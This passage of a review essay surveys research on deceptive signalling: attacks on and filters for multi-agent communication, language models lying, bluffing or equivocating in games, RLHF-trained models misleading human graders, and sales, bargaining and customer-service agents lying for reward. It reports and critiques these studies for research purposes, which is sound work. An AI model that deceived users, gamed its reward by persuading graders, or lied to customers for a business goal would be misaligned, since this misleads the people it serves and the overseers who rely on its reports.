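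Later work qualifies the result. *When to Communicate* (2026) reports that IC3Net's gate produces erratic communication during training, so measurements at one moment may be unrepresentative. *TarMAC* (2018), which describes a system that lets agents address messages to particular receivers, notes that without a gate every receiver still gets at least a small share of each message. An agent therefore can't hide its state from its competitors.

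### Filtering out false messages

Blumenkamp and Prorok's team defended itself by retraining. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, instead built a filter that checks messages before they reach the receivers. (They describe Blumenkamp and Prorok's attack as random noise, although the self-interested robot's messages were in fact trained.)

In one study, researchers first trained an attacker that takes over the messages of one agent in a cooperative team. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward, and it is penalized for straying too far from what that agent would have sent. It has no access to the other agents' weights. On a predator–prey task, it cut the team's reward by 40% in one version and 33% in another. On a traffic task, it lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%.

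The filter combines a detector, which estimates the probability that each message is malicious, with a second network that rewrites the messages the detector flags. Xue and colleagues froze the attacker and trained the filter to restore the team's reward. It restored almost all of the reward on the predator–prey task and brought the success rate on the traffic task back up to 96.4%. Both parts were necessary, since the team recovered poorly when the researchers replaced the rewriting network with a random message generator or flagged messages at random.

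This defense depends on several assumptions about the attacker:

- The compromised agent acts normally and only its messages change.
- If there are several attackers, they do not cooperate.
- During training, the designers know which messages are malicious and what the honest versions would have been.

The first assumption does not hold for Blumenkamp and Prorok's robot, which learned new movements along with its new messages. The last assumption holds in simulation, where an experimenter can corrupt messages, but outside simulation someone would need an independent way to find out which messages were false.

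The filter also relies on the attacker not adapting. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, the team's reward fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two predator–prey versions. They then built up collections of attackers and filters, training each new one against the current mixture on the other side. This improved the filter's performance against attackers by 2% to 11%, depending on the task.

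*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) describes an earlier filter with the same weakness. The filter weights each incoming message by how trustworthy it looks. In one set of results, the weights raised the cooperative agents' average score from 5.8 to 11.3 against a "naive" non-cooperative agent, close to the 11.8 they scored without any such agent. Against an "omniscient" one, the weights raised the score only from 7.4 to 8.3.

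Other defenses let receivers limit how much any message can affect them. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), each agent estimates how reliable a message is and gives doubtful ones less influence on its decision. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) offers a mathematical guarantee that holds even if an attacker changes up to half of the messages in any way. Its method bases decisions on different subsets of the messages, so that a majority of true messages can outweigh the false ones. This requires several senders to know something about the same fact. In the coverage task, only the robot itself knows which cells it has covered, so there is no majority to outweigh a false message.

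*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) describes a detector that looks for compromised agents instead of false messages, using the agents' behavior and the trust that a learned communication system assigns to them. On a simulated grid of 100 traffic signals, with 10% of the agents compromised, the detector scored 0.982 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 25 signals, it scored 0.843 against agents with falsified observations. The faults were scripted, such as always taking the same action, and an agent that learned to deceive might be harder to detect.

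*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces learned vectors with structured messages. A sender combines codes for an object, an attribute and a value by fixed algebraic operations, and anyone with the dictionary can reverse the operations. The messages survive noise better than the alternatives tested, and people can read them without training an interpreter. A sender could still encode a false value, so readability helps someone compare a message with the facts but doesn't reveal a lie by itself.

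Attacks have improved as well. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) describes an attack that uses knowledge of the target system to choose which messages to change, which agent to mislead and when. These choices increased the damage, particularly in complex environments and against more robust communication methods.

### Whichever side trains last

Prediction 2 is that adaptive receivers will discount misleading signals, which will reduce the sender's gain. In the experiments that trained the two sides in turn, the side trained last usually did better.

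| Experiment | Side trained last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenkamp and Prorok, coverage | Self-interested robot | It earns 128% more than when silenced |
| | Team | The robot earns 28% less than when silenced |
| Xue and colleagues, predator–prey | Attacker | Team's reward falls by 40% |
| | Filter | Team's reward returns almost to normal |
| | Attacker, again | Team's reward falls by about 30% |

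The receivers' recoveries support the prediction, and in Blumenkamp and Prorok's tasks the sender's gain disappeared entirely. But those receivers adapted to a sender that had stopped learning, which is the easiest case for them. The prediction assumes only that receivers adjust at least as fast as the sender, and when they didn't, the attacker succeeded a second time.

*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) tests this condition more directly, with both sides learning. It uses the covert communication task without the key, so Alice and Bob have no lasting advantage over Eve. When all three learned by the same method, Alice and Bob's reward was zero because they could not adapt faster than Eve. When only Alice and Bob's training corrected for outdated messages in their stored experience, they changed their code faster than Eve could follow, and she did worse than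 random guessing. A receiver that keeps learning can therefore still be misled as long as the sender adapts faster.

Prediction 2 is well supported when the receiver learns as fast as the sender, and fails when it learns more slowly. Nobody has yet trained all six of Blumenkamp and Prorok's robots at once, starting from the code they had developed as a team. That experiment would show whether the self-interested robot could keep part of its gain by lying rarely, as Skyrms and Barrett's simulated monkeys did, or whether the team would stop relying on messages.

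## Language models placed in games with conflicting interests

When language models play a game, they signal in sentences, and the words have meanings before the first round. Blumenkamp and Prorok could call a robot's message false only because the robots had first used their code truthfully as a team. If a language model writes that it found water in a forest, an experimenter can compare the sentence with what the model observed. Davis's puzzle, in which a child can always reinterpret a lie as a looser use of the word, is also much less of a problem, because one player's misuse of "water" for ten rounds doesn't change what the others take the word to mean. In Skyrms and Barrett's terms, the word got its meaning from cooperation among the people who wrote the training text.

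A language model's training text makes it harder to find the cause of a lie. The self-interested robot learned to send false maps because they led to reward. A language model has already been trained on text about poker, fraud and very probably the theory of the game it is playing. In the studies below, experimenters describe the game in a prompt and record what finished models do, without training them on the results. Reward in the game can't have made false statements more common, because it is only a number in the prompt. Under Fallis and Lewis's definition, deception depends on whether the sender misleads because it benefits from doing so. Experimenters have to infer this from the models' written plans, or from whether the models stop lying when it no longer benefits them.

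### Advisors that state the truth plus their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position in the Crawford–Sobel game, where the sender wants the receiver's act to exceed the state by a bias b. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message. They collected 39,569 replies at five levels of bias. A statistical procedure acted as the receiver, estimating from the collected messages which state each one indicated and choosing the average.

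The table compares the models with the most informative equilibrium. It gives information as a share of the maximum, with the states sorted into 20 equal bins. The last two columns show a receiver's loss if it takes a report of the state plus b at face value, and its loss in the equilibrium.

| Bias b | Information, models | Information, best equilibrium | Loss of a literal receiver | Receiver's loss, best equilibrium |
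|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0064 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0144 | 0.035 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the message format in 16.4% of its replies. The models revealed less information as the bias rose, as theory predicts, but still between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. Most of them reported the state plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff.

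A number that exaggerates the state is a false report. But a receiver that knows the sender exaggerates can subtract the bias, so the message doesn't mislead it and the sender gains nothing. Even a receiver that takes the number at face value does better than it would in equilibrium, because a small exaggeration lowers its reward less than a vague message does.

The result is weak evidence that the models are honest, because vagueness could not have helped the sender in this design. The statistical receiver adjusts to whatever code the sender uses, so the sender does best by being as informative as possible. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them.

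When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four older models almost never did. When the experimenters instead gave a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists, GPT-5.5 mostly accepted it and stated a correct interval in at most 2% of messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the true intervals in 9% to 35%. The formula is standard and probably appears in the training text, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model worked it out or remembered it.

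Free-form language also caused a measurement error. The original receiver read only the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as the value 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. It scored GPT-5.5 as using two intervals at b = 0.01, although the model had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. The researchers caught the error by checking the text of the messages.

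### Impostors that stay vague

In the party game Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete tasks, and a few are secretly impostors who kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. The prompts told the impostors their role and objective.

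The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive statements into three types. Falsification states something false, concealment leaves out relevant facts, and equivocation misleads with vague but technically true language, such as when an impostor says it was near Storage but didn't really see what happened. Equivocation made up 91.2% of deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the rest. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, and the human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

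Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training, which penalizes outright falsehoods but often rewards hedging, pushes models toward ambiguity. They tested only one model and had no version without safety training to compare it with. Other features of the experiment could also explain the result:

- About 98% of all statements were directives, such as a proposal to check a certain room. A proposal is neither true nor false, so the players seldom said anything that could be a lie.
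- Players had to speak at meetings, so an impostor could not protect itself by staying silent.
- Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have no reason to mislead anyone. Much of it may be Llama's ordinary way of talking.

Equivocation didn't measurably help the impostors, and no type of deception predicted which side won. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation (correlation 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games also had more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind.

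Llama's vagueness differs from that of a sender in the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium because it did not develop in response to the other players' disbelief and brought no advantage.

### False threats in a sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini play a game in which each agent builds industry and weapons, can attack its neighbors to steal their industry, and uses up a shared natural resource. If the resource runs out, everyone loses. The experimenters falsely told the agents that green industry restores the resource.

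In some versions, agents could declare whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues counted a declaration as a lie if the agent then did something else. Across about 18,700 declarations, the lie rate was 44% when the prompt didn't mention lying and 65% when it allowed it. Most of the lies were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the announced target. Permission to lie doubled the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. "Backstabbing", or promising peace and then attacking, accounted for only 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

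The 44% probably includes agents that changed their minds. An agent may sincerely plan an attack and call it off when the target has built more weapons. Bhandary and colleagues did not record private plans, so they can't tell such cases from lies. The low rate of backstabbing is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations. It would be low even if agents usually broke their promises of peace, as long as they rarely made any.

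The increase under permission is better evidence of intentional lying, though a model may take permission as a hint that lying is part of the game. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar effect among agents that bid against each other for contracts. The agents deceived by default at a rate above 0.84. Explicit permission raised the amount of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 on the paper's scale, but did not help the model win.

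Recording a model's private plans can separate lies from changes of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes these experiments, reports very different results for GPT-5.2 in different games. In the diner's dilemma, where a group splits the bill equally and each member gains by ordering the expensive meal, the model broke 96.7% of its commitments and had planned nearly all of these breaches. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player needs to accept a lower payoff than the others for everyone's benefit, it had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises. It typically announced that it would volunteer, then backed out once others had offered to do the same.

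These experiments also show that receivers don't always learn to discount false announcements. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma and announced first, the GPT agents broke 79% of their commitments. The Llama agent averaged 0.82 points per round and the GPT agents 2.37, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Shi thinks Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. These receivers can adapt only by reading about earlier rounds in their prompts, which was not enough to protect Llama.

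### What agents do when they can stay silent

An agent that has to announce something can hide its intentions only with a false or vague announcement. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tests agents without this requirement. In the simulation, four GPT-5.4 agents gather resources for a shared settlement that uses up food and water every round. Each agent sees only its own region. In each of ten rounds, it writes a plan that only the experimenters see, may send one public and one private message, and then acts.

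Each agent's prompt also contained a one-sentence goal. Aligned agents had to ensure that the settlement survived, and competing agents had to end with the most resources. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competing agent and one that had to visit every region. The experiment included 50 games for each type of group and produced 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

Fixed rules compared each report with a log of what its sender had personally seen:

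- **Fabrication:** the agent describes a region it has never visited, or mentions a resource or event it did not observe there.
- **Omission:** the agent saw an event but says that nothing happened.
- **Pragmatic distortion:** the agent uses vague words for a substantial quantity, such as "some" for five or more units.

The deception rate is the share of checkable messages that fall into one of these categories. To find out whether the deception was planned, a second copy of GPT-5.4 compared the private plans with the labels. It counted deception as planned only if the plan mentioned the same type, so if an agent planned to withhold something but invented something instead, the deception counted as unplanned. It also counted a round as planned deception if the agent wrote that it would withhold information and then sent no message.

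| | Aligned | Mixed | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Planned rounds without a deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Competing agents sent about half as many messages as aligned agents and hoarded what they gathered. In about 23% of all their rounds, they planned to withhold information but sent no deceptive message, so these rounds don't count toward the deception rate. Selective reports also count as truthful, such as when an agent sees new water and an approaching drought but reports only the water.

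Competing agents often sent nothing, so their silence gave the others little information. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, they mostly withheld information without misleading the others. This is suppression, as with the robots that turned off their lights at the food and the competing predators that closed their communication gates. Those agents developed the behavior through selection or training, while GPT-5.4 did so after being given a one-sentence goal.

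Competing agents deceived in 43.7% of their private messages and 16.3% of their public ones, even though the game had no reputation system to punish public lies. Shi suggests that models pick up different norms for public and private speech from their training data. The competing agents sent only 87 private messages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Whether conflict causes the deception

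In this simulation, aligned agents had the highest rate of deception per message, although they should deceive least if conflicting goals cause deception. The gap was wider per round because they also sent more messages. Shi concludes that deception doesn't require a conflict of interest and can arise when agents lack information, but there are several reasons to doubt that the aligned agents' messages show this.

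Some messages that the rules label as fabrications are true. If one agent sees gold in the mines and tells another, who passes it on, the rules count the second agent's message as a fabrication because that agent never visited the mines. Aligned agents talk more and have more reason to pass on news, so this rule could inflate their fabrication rate the most. It can't explain all of their fabrications, because 15.3% of their messages in the first round were labeled fabrications, before they had any news to pass on.

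Many of the remaining fabrications look like errors. In one game from an additional run, an aligned agent played by a smaller GPT-5.4 model reported three units of water in a forest that had none, for no apparent reason. Shi suspects that models fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible details, and that aligned agents do this more often because they try to keep the group informed. Such a message misleads the others, but nothing suggests that the sender benefits, so by Fallis and Lewis's definition it is a mistake.

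The ranking also depends on what counts as deception and how it is scored. Planned and unplanned deception together, including silence, occur in 24.85% of rounds for aligned agents, 22.35% for mixed groups and 30.80% for competing agents, so the competing agents rank first. An appendix to Shi's thesis gives deception rates of 32.44%, 22.37% and 17.51% for aligned, mixed and competing agents in what appear to be the same games, probably from an earlier version of the classifier. Aligned agents have the highest deception rate in both versions, but the other two groups change places, and the competing agents' rate of planned deception is 42.35% in the appendix instead of 24.65%.

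Even the aligned agents had partly conflicting interests. Every prompt included a rule that the agents would be ranked by personal gold if the settlement survived, and an instruction for each agent to consider what was in its own interest to share or "keep private". The prompt never mentions deception, but a model might take these lines as cues to play a secretive character, as it would in a strategy game or a spy story. Such role-play could explain some of the planned silence in all three groups. It is a weaker explanation for the aligned agents' fabrications, because their plans rarely mentioned deceiving anyone.

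The competing agents had a goal but no payoff table showing when a lie would help. Hoarding and saying little served the goal well enough. In the games with explicit payoffs, the same model could be honest or deceptive depending on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every commitment in the weakest-link game, where players gain by coordinating, but broke 61.9% of its commitments in the volunteer's dilemma. These games differ in more than their degree of conflict, so the comparison only suggests that incentives matter.

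Telling language models to be strategic may have little effect on how much they deceive. In a market game where agents could post public comments, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found no robust evidence that such a prompt changed how much the agents lied or withheld information. The study's design could not show whether the agents were unable or unwilling to deceive in more complex ways.

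A better test changes only whether lying benefits the sender. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes such experiments with 18 models playing cheap-talk games with two actions each. A mismatch between a model's message and its action counts as deception only if it serves the model's interest. Taylor and Bergen (2025), cited by Bhandary and colleagues, found that models misrepresent their intended actions in simple games when this gives them an advantage. This supports a link between conflict and lies about the sender's own next move. A false report about a distant region is weaker evidence of such a link, because the sender may not know what is there.

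## Language models trained on rewards that diverge from the listener's interest

Only studies that train language models on reward can show whether reward makes lying more common. In these studies, the language model is the sender, and its signal is an answer, a sales pitch or an offer. The receiver is a user or grader who can't easily check the facts. The model's reward is the receiver's approval, purchase or vote, so a false text that wins approval receives the same reward as a true one.

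The two sides' interests partly conflict. Suppose the model answers a fraction c of questions correctly, and the grader approves a fraction a of its correct answers and a fraction f of its wrong ones. The model's average reward is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Training can raise a language model's average reward by making more of its answers correct or by making its wrong answers more convincing. As an invented example, if half the answers are correct, graders approve 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1, then raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the average reward. Raising the approval of wrong answers by ten points adds 0.05. The advantage of persuasion over accuracy is therefore greatest when the model is often wrong and graders can barely tell, though this calculation doesn't show which is easier to learn.

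### What carries over from the small agents

The most common way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments. They then use policy gradients to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. As with the small agents, the update has no separate term for whether the outputs are true.

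The reward model also resembles a frozen partner because it usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it. This gives the language model many thousands of attempts to find the reward model's weak points. The people whose ratings the reward model imitates can adapt, but slowly, and they may never find out that an answer they approved was wrong.

A language model, unlike the networks in the sender–receiver games, starts with words that people already understand and mostly believe, so it can mislead them from its first sentence.

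Most of the small agents also had a single reward, whereas developers train language models on several objectives. Some of these favor honesty and may counteract what a reward for persuasion would teach.

Finally, people test and monitor language models and can withdraw them, whereas nobody supervised the small agents' signals. But oversight helps only as far as the overseers can judge what they see. Ward and colleagues prove that no agent has an incentive to deceive another about a fact that the other always observes before acting, so an overseer who could check every answer would remove the incentive. In RLHF, however, the reward comes from the overseers' imperfect judgments.

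### Bots that bargained over hats

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to bargain in English. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they don't reach a deal.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. They then used policy gradient to train a copy to raise its own score when bargaining with the imitator. They kept the imitator frozen because the bots' language drifted away from English when both sides learned. Before each turn, some versions also drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

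| Bot | Its score against the imitator | Imitator's score | Its score against people | People's score | Share of dialogues with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which a bot feigned interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. In their example, the bot valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It opened by offering its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else. When the partner refused, the bot asked for just the hats and gave up the ball and four books. It scored 10 and the partner 6. If the partner had known the bot's values, they could have held out for one of the hats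 and scored 8.

The opening demand made the books look valuable to the bot, so it probably misled the partner even though it wasn't a false statement. It is less clear that reward training taught the bot this tactic. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the bot used it or compare the bot with the imitator, and the bot in the example also planned ahead, so it could have found the tactic by simulating dialogues. Imitation alone is a less likely source, since the people in the original dialogues were generally honest.

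The bots also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer. In the human dialogues, such words usually came at the end, and partners rarely bargained further after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots had learned to expect their partners to stop bargaining too. People found the habit frustrating, and they preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn bot. The strongest bot's lead fell from 4.1 points against the imitator to 0.4 against people. Blumenkamp and Prorok's robot likewise lost its advantage once its teammates could respond.

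### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a model more misleading. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve puzzles.

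The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One imitated the judgments of graders who had worked without a time limit, and the other predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed its puzzle's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because human checkers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

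They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgments earned more money. Training barely raised the share of correct outputs, but it changed people's judgments a great deal.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
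|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, graders | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, readers were wrong more than half of the time, which is worse than guessing. In theory, a receiver who can adapt need not do worse than guessing for long. But these readers didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model, so they could hardly learn to distrust the trained one.

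The model invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the trained version's inventions more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions, which pushed checkers to rely on their own tests. Its incorrect programs often passed all three to five of those tests.

The researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is the best evidence from the training studies that a conflicting reward causes models to mislead people, because it comes from changing the reward.

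It is harder to say whether the model was deceiving anyone. The sender in a signaling game knows the state, but a model that picks the wrong answer may believe it, in whatever sense a model believes anything. The model's arguments are deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's definition, because they mislead and the reward for misleading keeps them common. The formal definition in the survey *AI Deception* also requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's. Wen and colleagues didn't check what the model believed, so it is unclear whether the arguments meet that requirement.

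In earlier work, a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' improved version of the detector did little better than chance on the coding model trained for approval, possibly because that model did not represent its answers as false.

### Sales, votes and likes

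In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the grader with a simulated market. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each read two versions and picked one.

In the simpler training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked each message for faults. The table leaves out the checks for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behavior.

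| Message and fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statement, numbers not in the source | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media post, numbers not in the source | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
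| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. The reported 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The abstract also pairs some numbers from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. It also sets Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

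The table still shows increases in ten of its twelve comparisons, but their cause is less certain. After training on winning messages, Qwen's pitches became 57% more likely to misrepresent the product, yet they won only 50.08% of contests against the untrained model's pitches. If the audience had been rewarding misrepresentation, Qwen should have won more often. The increase in misrepresentation was also small, at about five pitches in a thousand.

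Fine-tuning itself may have made the models less faithful to the source. El and Zou could have tested this with a control model trained on randomly chosen messages, but they report none. The results also varied with the audience. When the simulated characters had only traits such as age, sex and income instead of a biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but the average rise in election disinformation disappeared.

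El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 judgments (56.2%), which confirms that the persuasive skill carries over from simulated to real readers. The result doesn't show that false claims produced the preference, or that anyone believed them.

Neither audience received the product, so no customer could stop trusting a seller who had lied. El and Zou expect that real users, who can look things up and punish fabrication, might reduce the problem. A safeguard in OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their job to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements, but the service accepted the jobs on sales and social media.

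### Hagglers trained on profit

In a bargaining experiment, both sides can learn. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over groceries. The seller has a lowest acceptable price v_S and the buyer a higher maximum v_B. In each round, both write a message and name a price, and if the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint p. The rewards are

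$$r_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{v_B - p}{v_B - v_S} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{seller}} = \frac{p - v_S}{v_B - v_S}$$

and both are 0 without a deal. The rewards add up to 1 at any price, so both players want a deal but disagree about the price.

In the first set of experiments, the learner knew both price limits and faced a frozen partner that knew only its own limit and the range of the learner's. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), with 2 for withholding information without lying. After training, buyers moved the price in their favor by 45% of the gap between the two limits, and their honesty ratings fell by 0.35. Sellers moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the learning algorithm, and their honesty ratings fell by up to 0.72.

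The dialogues that Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe only partly support their conclusion that deception emerges from maximizing profit alone. In the example they print, training changed the model's offers but left its messages almost the same bland pleasantries. The judge read the whole transcript, including the offers, so it may have penalized hard bargaining as dishonesty. In one set of seller runs, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum. No lie about the seller's costs can make such a purchase worthwhile to a buyer that knows its limit, so this result is better evidence of a weak partner than of deception.

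In the second set, the buyer and seller shared the same weights, which kept learning. Prices shifted toward the seller instead of settling at an even split. The bots also closed fewer deals, and in some conditions they lost up to 14% of the total gains from trade. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43. The buyer's trust rose by about 0.15 points on a similar scale.

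This is the opposite of what the second prediction suggests for a receiver that adapts. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues' buyers had no memory of earlier bargains, and they shared weights with the sellers, so training in one role also changed the other.

Larger models can gain much more from such training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. It extracted more than twice as much surplus as much stronger general models, including a version of GPT-5.4. Training on profit can thus teach a model to persuade, which makes it more important to know whether the model also learns to lie.

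### Selection without retraining

Models can also adapt to reward without any change to their weights. In *Evolving Deception*, models bidding for contracts read the record of a bidding session, drew a lesson from it and rewrote their own instructions. After one revision in a setting that allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 0.12 to 0.56, and its bids contained more false claims.

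The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. A single revision can't establish that, because testing it would take many rounds of competition between liars and honest bidders. The client also chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone and never saw who could deliver, so an honest bidder had no way to profit from a good record.

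*EvoEmo* (2025) reports that sellers that evolved for a higher payoff used manipulative tactics, such as falsely claiming that another buyer was interested. The paper attributes this to selecting for payoff without penalizing the method, which favors any tactic that raises the price.

### Released models under a commercial incentive

These experiments use special training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instead tests 18 models largely as their developers released them. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, each model acts as a customer service agent. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, such as a refund to their card. The benchmark counts only the cases the model answers correctly. The model then receives a private business goal that favors denying the claim, but no instruction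 to lie.

When the customer started out distrustful, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 36%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never lied. On average, the 18 models lied in about 24% of cases. This rose to 69% when the prompt told them to lie, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still almost never did.

When the model lied to customers, it also failed to tell them what they were owed in 88% of cases involving security deposits and 86% of those involving vehicle recalls. These figures include conversations in which the prompt told the model to lie.

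The models lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones. Among the 11 models that lied most, 18% of lies succeeded with a distrustful customer and 58% with a trusting one. A sender that had learned from customers' reactions might have lied only to the trusting ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned a few open models. Training toward honest replies reduced lying significantly, while rewards that favored the company did not increase lying beyond noise. When the researchers instead graded replies on deception, the models lied no more often under the commercial incentive, but their lies succeeded more often in control conversations without that incentive. The researchers used a modest number of training dialogues, so they could have missed a small effect of the company's reward.

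Results from one setting may not hold in another. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which one player knows something the others don't, and all eight models deceived in it, at rates from 6% to 100%. When the other players knew that one player was informed, but not which one, six of the models deceived less, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6 still deceived at a high rate. A model may treat a lie in a game differently from a lie to a customer, so its honesty in customer service is weak evidence about how it would bargain.

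### From small agents to large models

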